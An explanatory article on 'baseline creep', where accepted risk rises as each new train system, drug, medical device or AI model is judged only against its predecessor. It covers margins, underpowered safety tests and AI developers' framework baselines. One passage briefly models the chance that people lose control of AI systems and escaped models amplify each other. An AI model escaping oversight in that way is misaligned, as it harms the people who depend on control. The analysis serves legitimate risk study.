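# Baseline creep: how risk can rise when each new system is judged against the last

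## What is baseline creep?

Baseline creep is a rise in accepted risk over a series of comparisons in which each newly accepted system becomes the reference for the next. The problem comes up with AI models, automated cars, drugs and medical devices, because new ones are often accepted for being no worse than something already in use.

In a made-up example, a city runs its trains with control system A and has 10 serious accidents a year. A supplier offers system B, which would result in 11. The regulator thinks one extra accident is too small a difference to matter, so it calls B no worse than A and lets the city install it. Some years later, a supplier offers system C, which would result in 12. The regulator compares C only with B, the system now in use, and approves it too. After ten such replacements, the city has 20 serious accidents a year, twice as many as at the start, although no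 single decision looked alarming.

A baseline is the system or state of the world against which someone compares a new system's risk. When the regulator looks at B, the baseline is A. Absolute risk is the total chance or amount of harm, stated without reference to another system: with B, 11 serious accidents a year. Marginal risk is the difference in risk that a system makes relative to a stated baseline, so B's marginal risk relative to A is one accident a year. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a method for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, write this as a subtraction:

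marginal risk = R(new) − R(baseline)

A positive result means added risk and a negative one means reduced risk. For a given system, the result depends only on the second term, the baseline. C's marginal risk is one accident a year relative to B and two relative to A.

R can be a single number or a list. Chen and colleagues use a list that includes reliability, security, fairness, privacy and cost. Because a new system can do better on one item and worse on another, they rank one system above another only if it is no worse on every item chosen for the comparison and better on at least one. Otherwise they call the two incomparable. A regulator who says "no worse overall" has usually traded some items against others, whether or not anyone recorded the trade.

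The margin is the amount by which a new system may be worse than its reference and still pass. In the train case it is one accident a year. Drug trials use margins routinely, and *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* describes two ways to set them. On an absolute scale, the new treatment's advantage over a placebo must stay above some threshold. On a relative scale, the new treatment must keep a given percentage of the existing treatment's effect. In a relative example from the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development, drug A works in 80% of pneumonia patients and the margin is 10%, so drug B can pass while working in 72%. If B then becomes the reference and the margin stays the same, a third drug can pass while working in just under 65%.

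That last step depends on a rolling baseline, which keeps moving to the newest accepted system or the current state of the world. The regulator uses one when comparing C with B. A fixed baseline stays tied to one date or one system for all later comparisons. If the regulator had kept A as the baseline, C would have failed, because it is two accidents worse than A, which exceeds the margin.

### Why compare at all?

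People sometimes propose limits on absolute risk, which would seem simpler than comparing one system with another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers, as an illustration, a limit under which an AI system poses unacceptable risk if, in any year, it has a chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This limit is clear, but nobody can check it by counting events, because a system exactly at the limit would be expected to cause only one in ten million years.

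Engineers in older industries can often estimate a figure like this from the failure records of components. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* that nuclear engineers usually state risk as a probability, often from historical failure rates, while estimates for the most capable AI models are more qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from expert judgment. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give much the same reason for preferring comparisons: catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Two systems can still be comparable when the absolute probability for each is uncertain.

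When two systems are compared, unknowns that affect both equally cancel out. Nobody knows how many people would try to make a biological weapon, but a researcher can give the same planning task to one group with an AI model and another with only a search engine, and see which does better. This measures the difference in their performance on the task, though it doesn't give the probability of an attack.

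Chen and colleagues find the same difficulty in ordinary office work. In their example, two people score every application an organisation receives, and it wants to replace one of them with a language model. The organisation has no record of which past decisions were correct, so it cannot work out an error rate for the old arrangement or the new one. Sometimes the right answer is unknowable, as when a defendant is held in jail and no one can find out what they would have done on bail. Sometimes it emerges years later, costs too much to establish, or could easily be collected but the organisation prefers not to. Evaluators can still give both arrangements the same applications and compare, for instance, how consistently each one scores them.

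A second reason to compare is that decision-makers want to know what a decision would change. If a model only repeats what a search engine already finds, withholding the model prevents very little harm. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger suitable for developers' special rules on extreme risks.

Both reasons seem sound to me as far as they go.

 

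Comparing a new system with a baseline does not measure the risk of the baseline itself. Chen and colleagues write that existing arrangements are usually considered acceptable because they fit established practice and have not caused a major failure, or because nothing better is available. Hardly anyone has quantified their risks, so a new system that matches such a baseline may be quite dangerous without the comparison showing it.

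### Four baselines for AI models

For AI models, Williams and colleagues set out four baselines that an evaluator might choose.

Human performance is the most familiar baseline. The evaluator gives people and the model the same task and compares the results. The outcome depends heavily on who the people are, especially when automated cars are compared with human drivers. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such comparisons won't mean much until human baselines in AI testing are more rigorous and transparent, and they provide a checklist for reporting these baselines.

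An evaluator can also use the world at an earlier date, often 2023, as the baseline. Of the four baselines, only this one is fixed by definition. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses the term "pre-AI baseline" for a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 account.

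The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline because the developer already has it and knows how it performed in the same tests, but this baseline changes with every release. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example of using a previous model as the baseline.

Finally, a developer can compare its model with a competitor's. If a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards (measures that limit a model's misuse, theft or harmful behaviour), the developer may argue that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues consider this unusual by the standards of other industries. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

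A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available from any developer, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A new model can appear to add a lot of risk compared with what was available in 2023, but almost none compared with last month's releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that a shift to post-AI baselines could let every model appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

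### The same claim in older safety rules

Developers in several industries set out their reasoning in a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as an organised argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. "Safe enough" can mean that its risk is below an absolute limit, like the one-in-ten-million figure above, or that it is no worse than a reference.

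Rules of the second sort long predate modern AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Researchers at Université Gustave Eiffel now apply a close variant to autonomous trains. In the United States, as *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains, the maker of a medical device can get clearance by showing that it is at least as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, known as the predicate device.

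### Names for the problem

Specialists in different fields have noticed the drift separately and given it different names, and the names do not cover quite the same thing.

The Frontier Model Forum describes "risk creep" in AI, in which many models each add a small amount of risk and none crosses a threshold alone, but the total becomes large. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. The concern is partly about combined risk because models from different developers remain in use side by side, whereas in the train example each system replaced the one before it.

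Drug regulators and statisticians use the term bio-creep for a risk in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin. The risk, as defined in a passage quoted in FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010), is that successive generations of drugs, each tested against a different predecessor, become less and less effective until regulators approve one that is "no more effective than a placebo". The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the use of these trials in *New Drug Approval* (2010) and, according to the blog's headline, found no evidence of bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) applies the term to medical software. In its simulation of gradually deteriorating updates,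 bio-creep occurred consistently under a rule that compared each update only with the last approved version.

For medical devices, baseline creep is called predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a paper on the US clearance route, describes a cycle in which regulators repeatedly clear devices that differ slightly from their predicates, the earlier devices they are judged against, in materials, power source or the part of the body they treat. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one example. In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a kit that screens for illicit drugs. The kit served as the predicate for software, cleared in 2005, that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. That software then served as the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where in the body a tumour began. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database,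 but they have little else in common.

The purpose of the device drifted over this chain. The tumour test may be good, but the chain gives little reason to think so. Chains can also be much longer than three links. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found that their predicates went back seven generations on average.

### Movement towards greater safety

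A moving baseline can also tighten the standard. If each new train system is safer than the last, and the regulator always compares with the newest, then a design that would have passed twenty years ago now fails, even though it would still pass against a fixed baseline. Shapiro (2019), in *Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?*, reports a similar concern at the FDA that device makers too often rely on old predicates, and the agency's push for newer ones.

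French rules for trams and metros show how a regulator can require the safety baseline to rise over time. *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011), a guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, quotes a 2003 decree that required a new system's overall safety to be at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems. A 2017 decree added that the comparison must take account of operating experience and of changes in the state of the art, meaning current standards and technical guides.

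STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) sets out the requirements for using an existing system as a project's reference. That system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect, and should preferably have entered service recently. The project team must then list every gap between today's standards and those behind the reference system, and either close or justify each one. The team may not claim a safety benefit from passengers who switch from the road to the new line, because measuring trams against road traffic would lower the safety of future systems. Even a faithful copy of a tramway already in service does not necessarily qualify for authorisation.

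## How can risk rise when every system is judged no worse than the last?

If "no worse than" meant exactly what it says, baseline creep could not happen. When system B has no more risk than A, and C has no more than B, C cannot have more than A:

if R(B) ≤ R(A) and R(C) ≤ R(B), then R(C) ≤ R(A)

The relation "no worse than" is transitive, so if each system is at least as safe as the one before, the last is at least as safe as the first, however long the chain. The same is true when the risk R is a list, provided that each new system is no worse on every item.

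Risk per system can rise along a chain of comparisons only if at least one of them allowed more risk than "no worse" implies, relied on wrong facts or left something out. In practice, people usually claim only that a new system is close enough to the old one in safety, on the evidence they have and for the harms they chose to count. Each of those qualifications leaves room for risk to rise.

### Margins compound

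The regulator in the train example allowed a margin of one accident at each step, and "at most one accident worse" is not transitive. With a fixed margin of d per step, the risk after n steps can reach

r_0 + nd

where r_0 is the risk of the first system.

A percentage margin does more damage over a long chain, because each step allows a percentage of a number that has already grown. If the margin is m, the limit after n steps is

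r_n ≤ r_0(1 + m)^n

With m = 5%, the risk can double in fifteen steps. A 10% margin allows a doubling in eight steps and a 1% margin in seventy. How much this matters depends on how often people replace the system. A railway that changes its control system every twenty years would take three centuries to complete fifteen steps, while a developer that releases a model every two months would take two and a half years.

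For drugs, the margin often applies to the benefit instead of the harm. Some trials require a new drug to keep at least half of the older drug's effect, and *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* uses this threshold. If three successive drugs each keep only half of the previous drug's effect, the third has an eighth of the original effect.

These formulas give the largest loss of safety that a margin permits. A successor that is just as safe as its reference uses up none of the margin, but a system can also pass when the evidence shows it is worse. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), an introduction to non-inferiority trials, describes a trial with a margin of 3 points. Its confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2.7 to 1.5 points worse. The new drug passes because the whole range is within the margin, even though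 the range includes only results worse than the existing drug's and the trial has therefore shown that the new drug is inferior.

That can be sensible, for instance if the new drug has fewer side effects. But it becomes a problem when the next trial uses this drug as its reference and nobody accounts for the loss doctors have already accepted. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) likewise point out that a series of updates to an AI model, each with a tolerated loss, can leave it far worse than the original.

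### Harm that the test misses

Even a regulator who allows no margin has to rely on tests, and failing to show that a system is worse is a much weaker result than showing that it is no worse.

Suppose the first system averages 10 incidents per test period over the long run, though the count in any one period might easily be 7 or 14. Each successor's true incident rate is 30% higher than that of the system before it. At every step, an evaluator runs fresh tests of equal length on the new system (the candidate) and the one before it (the reference), and counts the incidents in each. The evaluator then subtracts the reference's count from the candidate's and divides the result by the square root of the two counts' sum, which is roughly how much the difference varies by chance. The candidate fails if the result is above 1.645. This is an ordinary one-sided 5% test, so it would wrongly fail an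 equally safe candidate about one time in twenty.

At the first step, the true difference is 3 incidents and the chance variation is about 4.8, so a typical result is around 0.6 (3 divided by 4.8). This is well below the limit, and the candidate passes about 85% of the time.

| Step | Expected incidents, reference | Expected incidents, candidate | Chance that the candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
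| 1 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 85% |
| 2 | 13.0 | 16.9 | 82% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 80% |
| 4 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 76% |
| 5 | 28.6 | 37.1 | 72% |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives about a 3 in 10 chance that all five successors pass. The fifth successor then has about 37 expected incidents, nearly four times as many as the first system. Comparing the fifth successor directly with the first system, using the same test and amount of data, would have detected the difference about 99% of the time.

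The example is harsher than most real chains because every successor is worse by the same amount. The evaluator also stops at least one candidate in 7 cases out of 10. But it stops none in the other 3, which is a lot for a rule that seems to forbid any increase in risk.

The obvious fix is to reverse the burden of proof. In a non-inferiority test, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes for prediction models, the evaluator assumes the candidate is unacceptably worse and drops that assumption only if the data contradict it. Uncertainty then counts against the candidate instead of in its favour.

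Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a new model is truly 0.20 worse than the old one on some score, the tolerance is 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 0.10. They calculate that releasing the model unless the test detects harm would let it through 56% of the time, while requiring evidence of non-inferiority would let it through less than 0.1% of the time.

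They also simulated a model that developers check on 32 separate slices, such as languages or groups of customers, with 512 examples for each. The model was slightly beyond the tolerance on one slice. It passed the rule that tests for harm in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. With only one slice, it passed the first rule in 92.7% of trials. Checking more slices made that rule easier to pass because evaluators who run many tests usually demand stronger evidence of harm from each, to avoid false alarms. Releasing a model so slightly beyond the tolerance would do little harm once, but nothing prevents the same mistake at the next release.

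Poor testing also helps a candidate pass. Schumi and Wittes imagine a drug trial in which random assignment goes wrong and each group ends up with half its patients on the new drug and half on the old one. The groups will look alike whatever the drugs do, so the new drug will very likely pass as non-inferior. A non-inferiority test therefore needs a careful trial as well as the right burden of proof.

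It also needs a lot of data. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example wants evidence that the candidate is less than 30% worse than its reference. With about 10 incidents for each system, a candidate exactly as safe as the reference would pass only about one time in seven. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need about 180 incidents for each system, which is too many to wait for when the incidents are train crashes. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small networks that read handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test examples per digit, and none of their proposed updates passed in any of five runs, even in a second experiment where the updates were more accurate on average than the original.

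AI safety tests are often too small to detect even fairly large differences between models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often each of eight widely used sets of test questions would detect that one model produces harmful answers half as often as another, 0.5% of the time instead of 1%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect the difference 22.6% of the time, and the largest set, with 2,100, would detect it 59.3% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require about 3,700 prompts per model. The 1% rate is an assumption, so these figures reflect the size of the tests and not the behavior of any particular model. The calculation is the same if the new model is the worse one, so a developer using a test the size of AdvBench would miss a doubling of the harm rate from 0.5% to 1% more than three times in four.

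For rarer harms, two models can get the same test score even when one is much worse. By Kaur's figures, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts, and a model that is ten times worse still has a 59% chance. Both would score perfectly more than half the time, and the developer could then truthfully report that the test found no increase.

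*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reanalysed a claim that OpenAI's o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The two public test sets used had 250 and 313 prompts, too few to support the claim at the usual level of confidence. The claim held up only because OpenAI had also used larger internal tests.

### Many systems side by side

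Unlike the city's control systems, AI models often stay in use alongside their successors and competitors. Even an exact comparison between two models does not measure how many are in use.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with the risk that people lose control of an AI system. If one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second model with the same chance could double the total. With n independent models the chance of at least one event is

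1 − 0.99^n

which comes to about 10% for ten models and 39% for fifty. Every one of the fifty is exactly as safe as the first. The true figure could be higher, because escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

An evaluator could instead ask how much a new model adds to the total risk already in the world. This measures the right quantity, but ignored margins can still add up. If evaluators ignore any addition below 5% of the current total, the total can grow by almost 5% with each model, and fifteen models can double it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Growth would be exponential only if the amount evaluators ignore grows in proportion to the total, as it does here. If they ignore a fixed amount each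 time, growth is linear, which is slower but still unlimited.

The risks of separate models do not always add up. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one capable model, and a second of equal ability might give them little more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that only replicate what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and rates their net added risk as minimal. Williams and colleagues reply that this depends on the attacker knowing about the other model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can be more useful together. I suspect misuse grows more slowly than the number of models, but probably still grows.

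When risks are large, a comparison with the current state of the world becomes more lenient as the world becomes more dangerous. In a dispute on the forum LessWrong, under the title *marginal risk is bs*, one participant gives the case of three AI developers who each carry an independent 80% risk of disaster. The first developer to start raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%, the second raises it to 96%, and the third to 99.2%. The third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, although it is just as dangerous as the first. These figures contradict another participant's argument that, with only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total.

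### More use of the same system

Safety figures often come as rates, such as accidents per kilometre or harmful answers per million conversations. The harm that people suffer is the rate multiplied by the amount of use:

harm = rate per use × number of uses

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million, and people have 10 million conversations with it each month. That makes 10 cases a month. Its successor has the same rate but is more popular, with 200 million conversations a month, so there are 200 cases. Even if the successor were twice as safe per conversation, there would be 100. Williams and colleagues expect this pattern for several kinds of accident, including bad health advice and chatbots that assist suicide attempts.

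A limit on absolute risk can also let total risk rise if it applies to each use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If every aircraft exactly met that limit, the chance of such a failure in a year would be about 1% with 10 million flight-hours and nearly 10% with 100 million.

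More use can sometimes reduce total harm. If passengers give up driving for a safer train, railway accidents may rise while overall deaths fall, so the total should include harm from whatever the new use replaced. But a regulator who expected 10 cases a month when approving the chatbot has not agreed to 200.

### Choosing the reference

Some rules require a new system to be no worse than one already in use, but do not specify which one. If the applicant may choose, the effective standard is the most dangerous system that qualifies for the comparison.

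Suppose a city's control system A has 10 accidents a year and its replacement, B, has 6. A supplier now offers C, which has 10, and compares it with A. The comparison is accurate, but if the city adopts C, accidents rise from 6 back to 10. If no margin is allowed, this can only undo past improvements, since no new system can be worse than the worst one accepted before. If a new system may be worse than its reference by a margin m, each applicant can choose the worst system accepted so far as its reference, and the accident rate of the worst accepted system can again grow by a factor of (1 + m) at every step. The choice of reference is a current issue for US medical devices, whose makers propose their own predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison.

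The same thing can happen without anyone looking for a weak reference. Williams and colleagues point out that if AI developers are allowed to lower their safeguards to match a competitor's, the least responsible developer sets the baseline for the whole industry. If one developer abandons a safety norm, the baseline could drop suddenly as the others try to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

Schumi and Wittes ask for a "fair fight" between a new drug and its comparator, which would rule out, for example, testing against an older drug at less than its best dose. It's less clear how much applicants gain by choosing which approved drug to test against. In the simulated trials of *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, choosing the drug that looked easiest to match instead of the one with the best estimated effect made little difference. Applicants see only estimates, and a high estimate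 may come from a good drug or a lucky trial. I expect the choice to matter more where everyone can see which systems are worst, for example from public accident records.

Developers can also choose which version of a model to submit. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer with 100 versions of a model, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and gave each a valid test with a 5% error rate. If the developer could release any version that passed, a bad one was released 97.5% of the time. Adjusting the test for the number of versions cut this to 3.0%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tried, as well as how the chosen one scored.

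### Changes in the measure or the conditions

The transitivity argument requires R to mean the same thing in every comparison. Kaur points out that the harm rate in an AI test depends on the model and on how testers try to provoke harm, how they score the answers, which threat they have in mind and how they draw their sample. Changing any of these testing choices alters the rate even if the model stays the same. If B matched A on one year's test and C matched B on a later one, nobody has compared C with A. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers also lack a shared baseline, so it may be impossible to combine comparisons by different developers.

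Keeping the same measurements is not enough if the regulator combines them badly. In this made-up case, a regulator counts three kinds of accident and accepts any system that improves on its predecessor in at least two of them:

| System | Collisions | Fires | Door injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 14 | 32 |
| C | 8 | 14 | 13 | 35 |
| D | 14 | 13 | 12 | 39 |

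B has fewer collisions and fires than A. C has fewer collisions and door injuries than B. D has fewer fires and door injuries than C. Each step improves two counts out of three, yet D is worse than A on all three. This result doesn't depend on a margin or on measurement error. A regulator who required every system to be no worse than the last on each item would have stopped B, and one who compared totals would have stopped it too.

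Conditions can change even if the measure stays the same. Evaluators who rely on an old result for the reference assume constancy, meaning that it still performs as it did when first tested. An antibiotic that once cured 80% of patients might cure only 60% after bacteria become resistant. A new drug that matches it today also cures 60%, but an evaluator who relies on the old trial will credit the new drug with 80%. Failures of constancy were the largest source of drift in the drug-trial simulations.

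AI models can also change after the comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users of an open-weight model can weaken its protections by training it further, so a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm the model may later cause. It advises developers to retest a model after any material change to its training data, the tools it can use or how it is released.

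### When comparisons push risk down

The same process can make systems safer. Suppose the rule has no margin, uses the safest system so far as the reference, and relies on accurate tests of everything that matters. Then

r_n ≤ the lowest of r_0, r_1, …, r_(n−1)

Risk per system can never rise under this rule, and it falls each time someone introduces a safer design. If each new system is 5% safer than the last, the risk has halved by the fourteenth step. Nobody has to decide in advance how safe the systems should eventually be. Europe's GAMAB principle for transport works in this direction if read strictly. The drawback is that regulators must reject systems that are slightly more dangerous but much cheaper or more useful.

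A looser rule can still go with falling risk. Write g_1 for the true change in risk at the first accepted step, g_2 for the next, and so on:

r_n = r_0(1 + g_1)(1 + g_2) … (1 + g_n)

If the test works, the margin limits how large each g can be, but it does not determine g. Suppose accepted systems alternate between being 10% less risky and 5% more risky than their predecessors. Each pair of steps multiplies the risk by 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, so after twenty steps the risk is 43% lower, even though half of the systems were riskier than the ones they replaced.

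So whether risk rises or falls depends on which designs applicants submit and how many of the worse ones are approved. If suppliers lose money or customers when accidents happen, most new designs will probably be safer than the old ones, and a small margin or a noisy test won't raise risk much. If suppliers compete mainly on price or performance, they have a reason to use up the margin every time.

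I think frontier AI is closer to the second case. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers can judge a new model's relative risk by comparing its abilities with those of models they have already evaluated. Consistently lower scores on biology tests, for example, are some evidence that the new model's biological risk is lower too. But developers usually release a new frontier model because it is more capable than the last one. The risk from such a model is lower only if better safeguards more than offset its added ability.

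Total harm also depends on the number of systems and how much they are used. If use doubles every year, harm per use has to halve every year to keep the total constant.

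## Which baselines do AI developers' safety rules use, and are they defensible?

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and which safeguards it will use in response. The companies write these rules themselves, so they also choose the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reviewed the frameworks and found that developers do not consistently specify whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline.

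They recommend that developers state which of these baselines they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. Better reporting alone would not reduce the combined risk from all models. They also want developers to prepare to reduce that risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

Under a safety framework, a company has to decide whether a model would be dangerous without safeguards and whether it is safe enough to release with them. It can use a different baseline for each decision. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same split in traditional risk management, which separates inherent risk, before any protective measures, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. Most mature safety-critical industries use these concepts with a stable baseline. Several AI developers use a fixed date as the baseline for inherent risk and their rivals as the baseline for residual risk.

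### Anthropic's rule on rivals

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter controls for more dangerous ones, and defined the levels by risk relative to a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems. The baseline could still move, so a model could drop to a lower level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic refused to count the effect of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

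Williams and colleagues found one narrow exception in the 2023 text. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was acting so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

The exception became much wider in October 2024, when Anthropic released version 2.0. Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also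 committed to keeping more conservative safeguards than the other developer. The clause remained in version 2.2, of May 2025.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers, so one company cannot keep it low alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

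The detailed rules appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with an estimate of the absolute risk that remains for each threat after safeguards. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high, but justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, the report must also cover:

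- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and how this affected the decision
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

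These rules make an argument from rivals' risk easier to see and harder to get approved, but they also make it an ordinary part of the process. The 2023 policy had reserved it for emergencies. Anthropic's strictest promises now depend on what its rivals do. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has no clear lead and every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay if necessary. The second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such an argument. Anthropic would then still "strongly consider" a pause, but it has not committed to one.

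The newer wording is stricter, though, on one important threat. Whatever other companies do, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 2.2 had let it lower its required safeguards towards a rival's level.

The test for novel chemical and biological weapons also still uses a fixed baseline. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a rare specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A developer therefore cannot clear a model on this test merely because the models of 2025 were already dangerous.

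People disagree about how much the 2026 rewrite changed. Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with the 2024 clause. An Anthropic employee, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the policy had always included language warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter replied that Anthropic could have said directly that the policy was conditional, but had presented it as unconditional.

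The text partly supports both. Anthropic opened version 2.2 by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", and put the clause on rivals on page 13.

### OpenAI and four other developers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, did not mention competitors' models as a reason to change its safeguards. The second, in April 2025, did so in a section headed "marginal risk". If another developer releases a model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI would class that model as highly dangerous, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards against the same kind of danger. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer,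 and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk uses a much older baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. The research organisation METR quotes OpenAI's criteria in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to those 2021 tools. OpenAI names no date for the next level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

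A made-up example shows how the two baselines work together. Suppose novices complete 10% of a dangerous planning task with 2021 tools, 38% with a rival's model that lacks safeguards, and 40% with OpenAI's new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 tools, so OpenAI might class it as High and require strong safeguards. But it adds only 2 points over the rival's model, and OpenAI might then use that small difference to argue for weaker safeguards.

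Google DeepMind did not refer to rivals' models in its first framework, in 2024. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025, but kept a narrower rule that lets it adjust its security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. The Frontier Model Forum had earlier quoted a different condition from Google, which compared the model with widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Unlike another company's weak security, a record without known harm is at least some evidence of safety.

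Meta's February 2025 framework makes the comparison part of its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, one that would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this rule has the odd result that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because neither would be unique. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

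Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives a material advantage over "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models.

| Developer and version | Baseline for judging a model's danger | Effect of rivals' models on safeguards or release |
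|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons | Can help justify going ahead, with extra disclosure; board and trust must approve if they play a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | Can justify weaker safeguards, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A world without generative AI, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Can justify weaker security |
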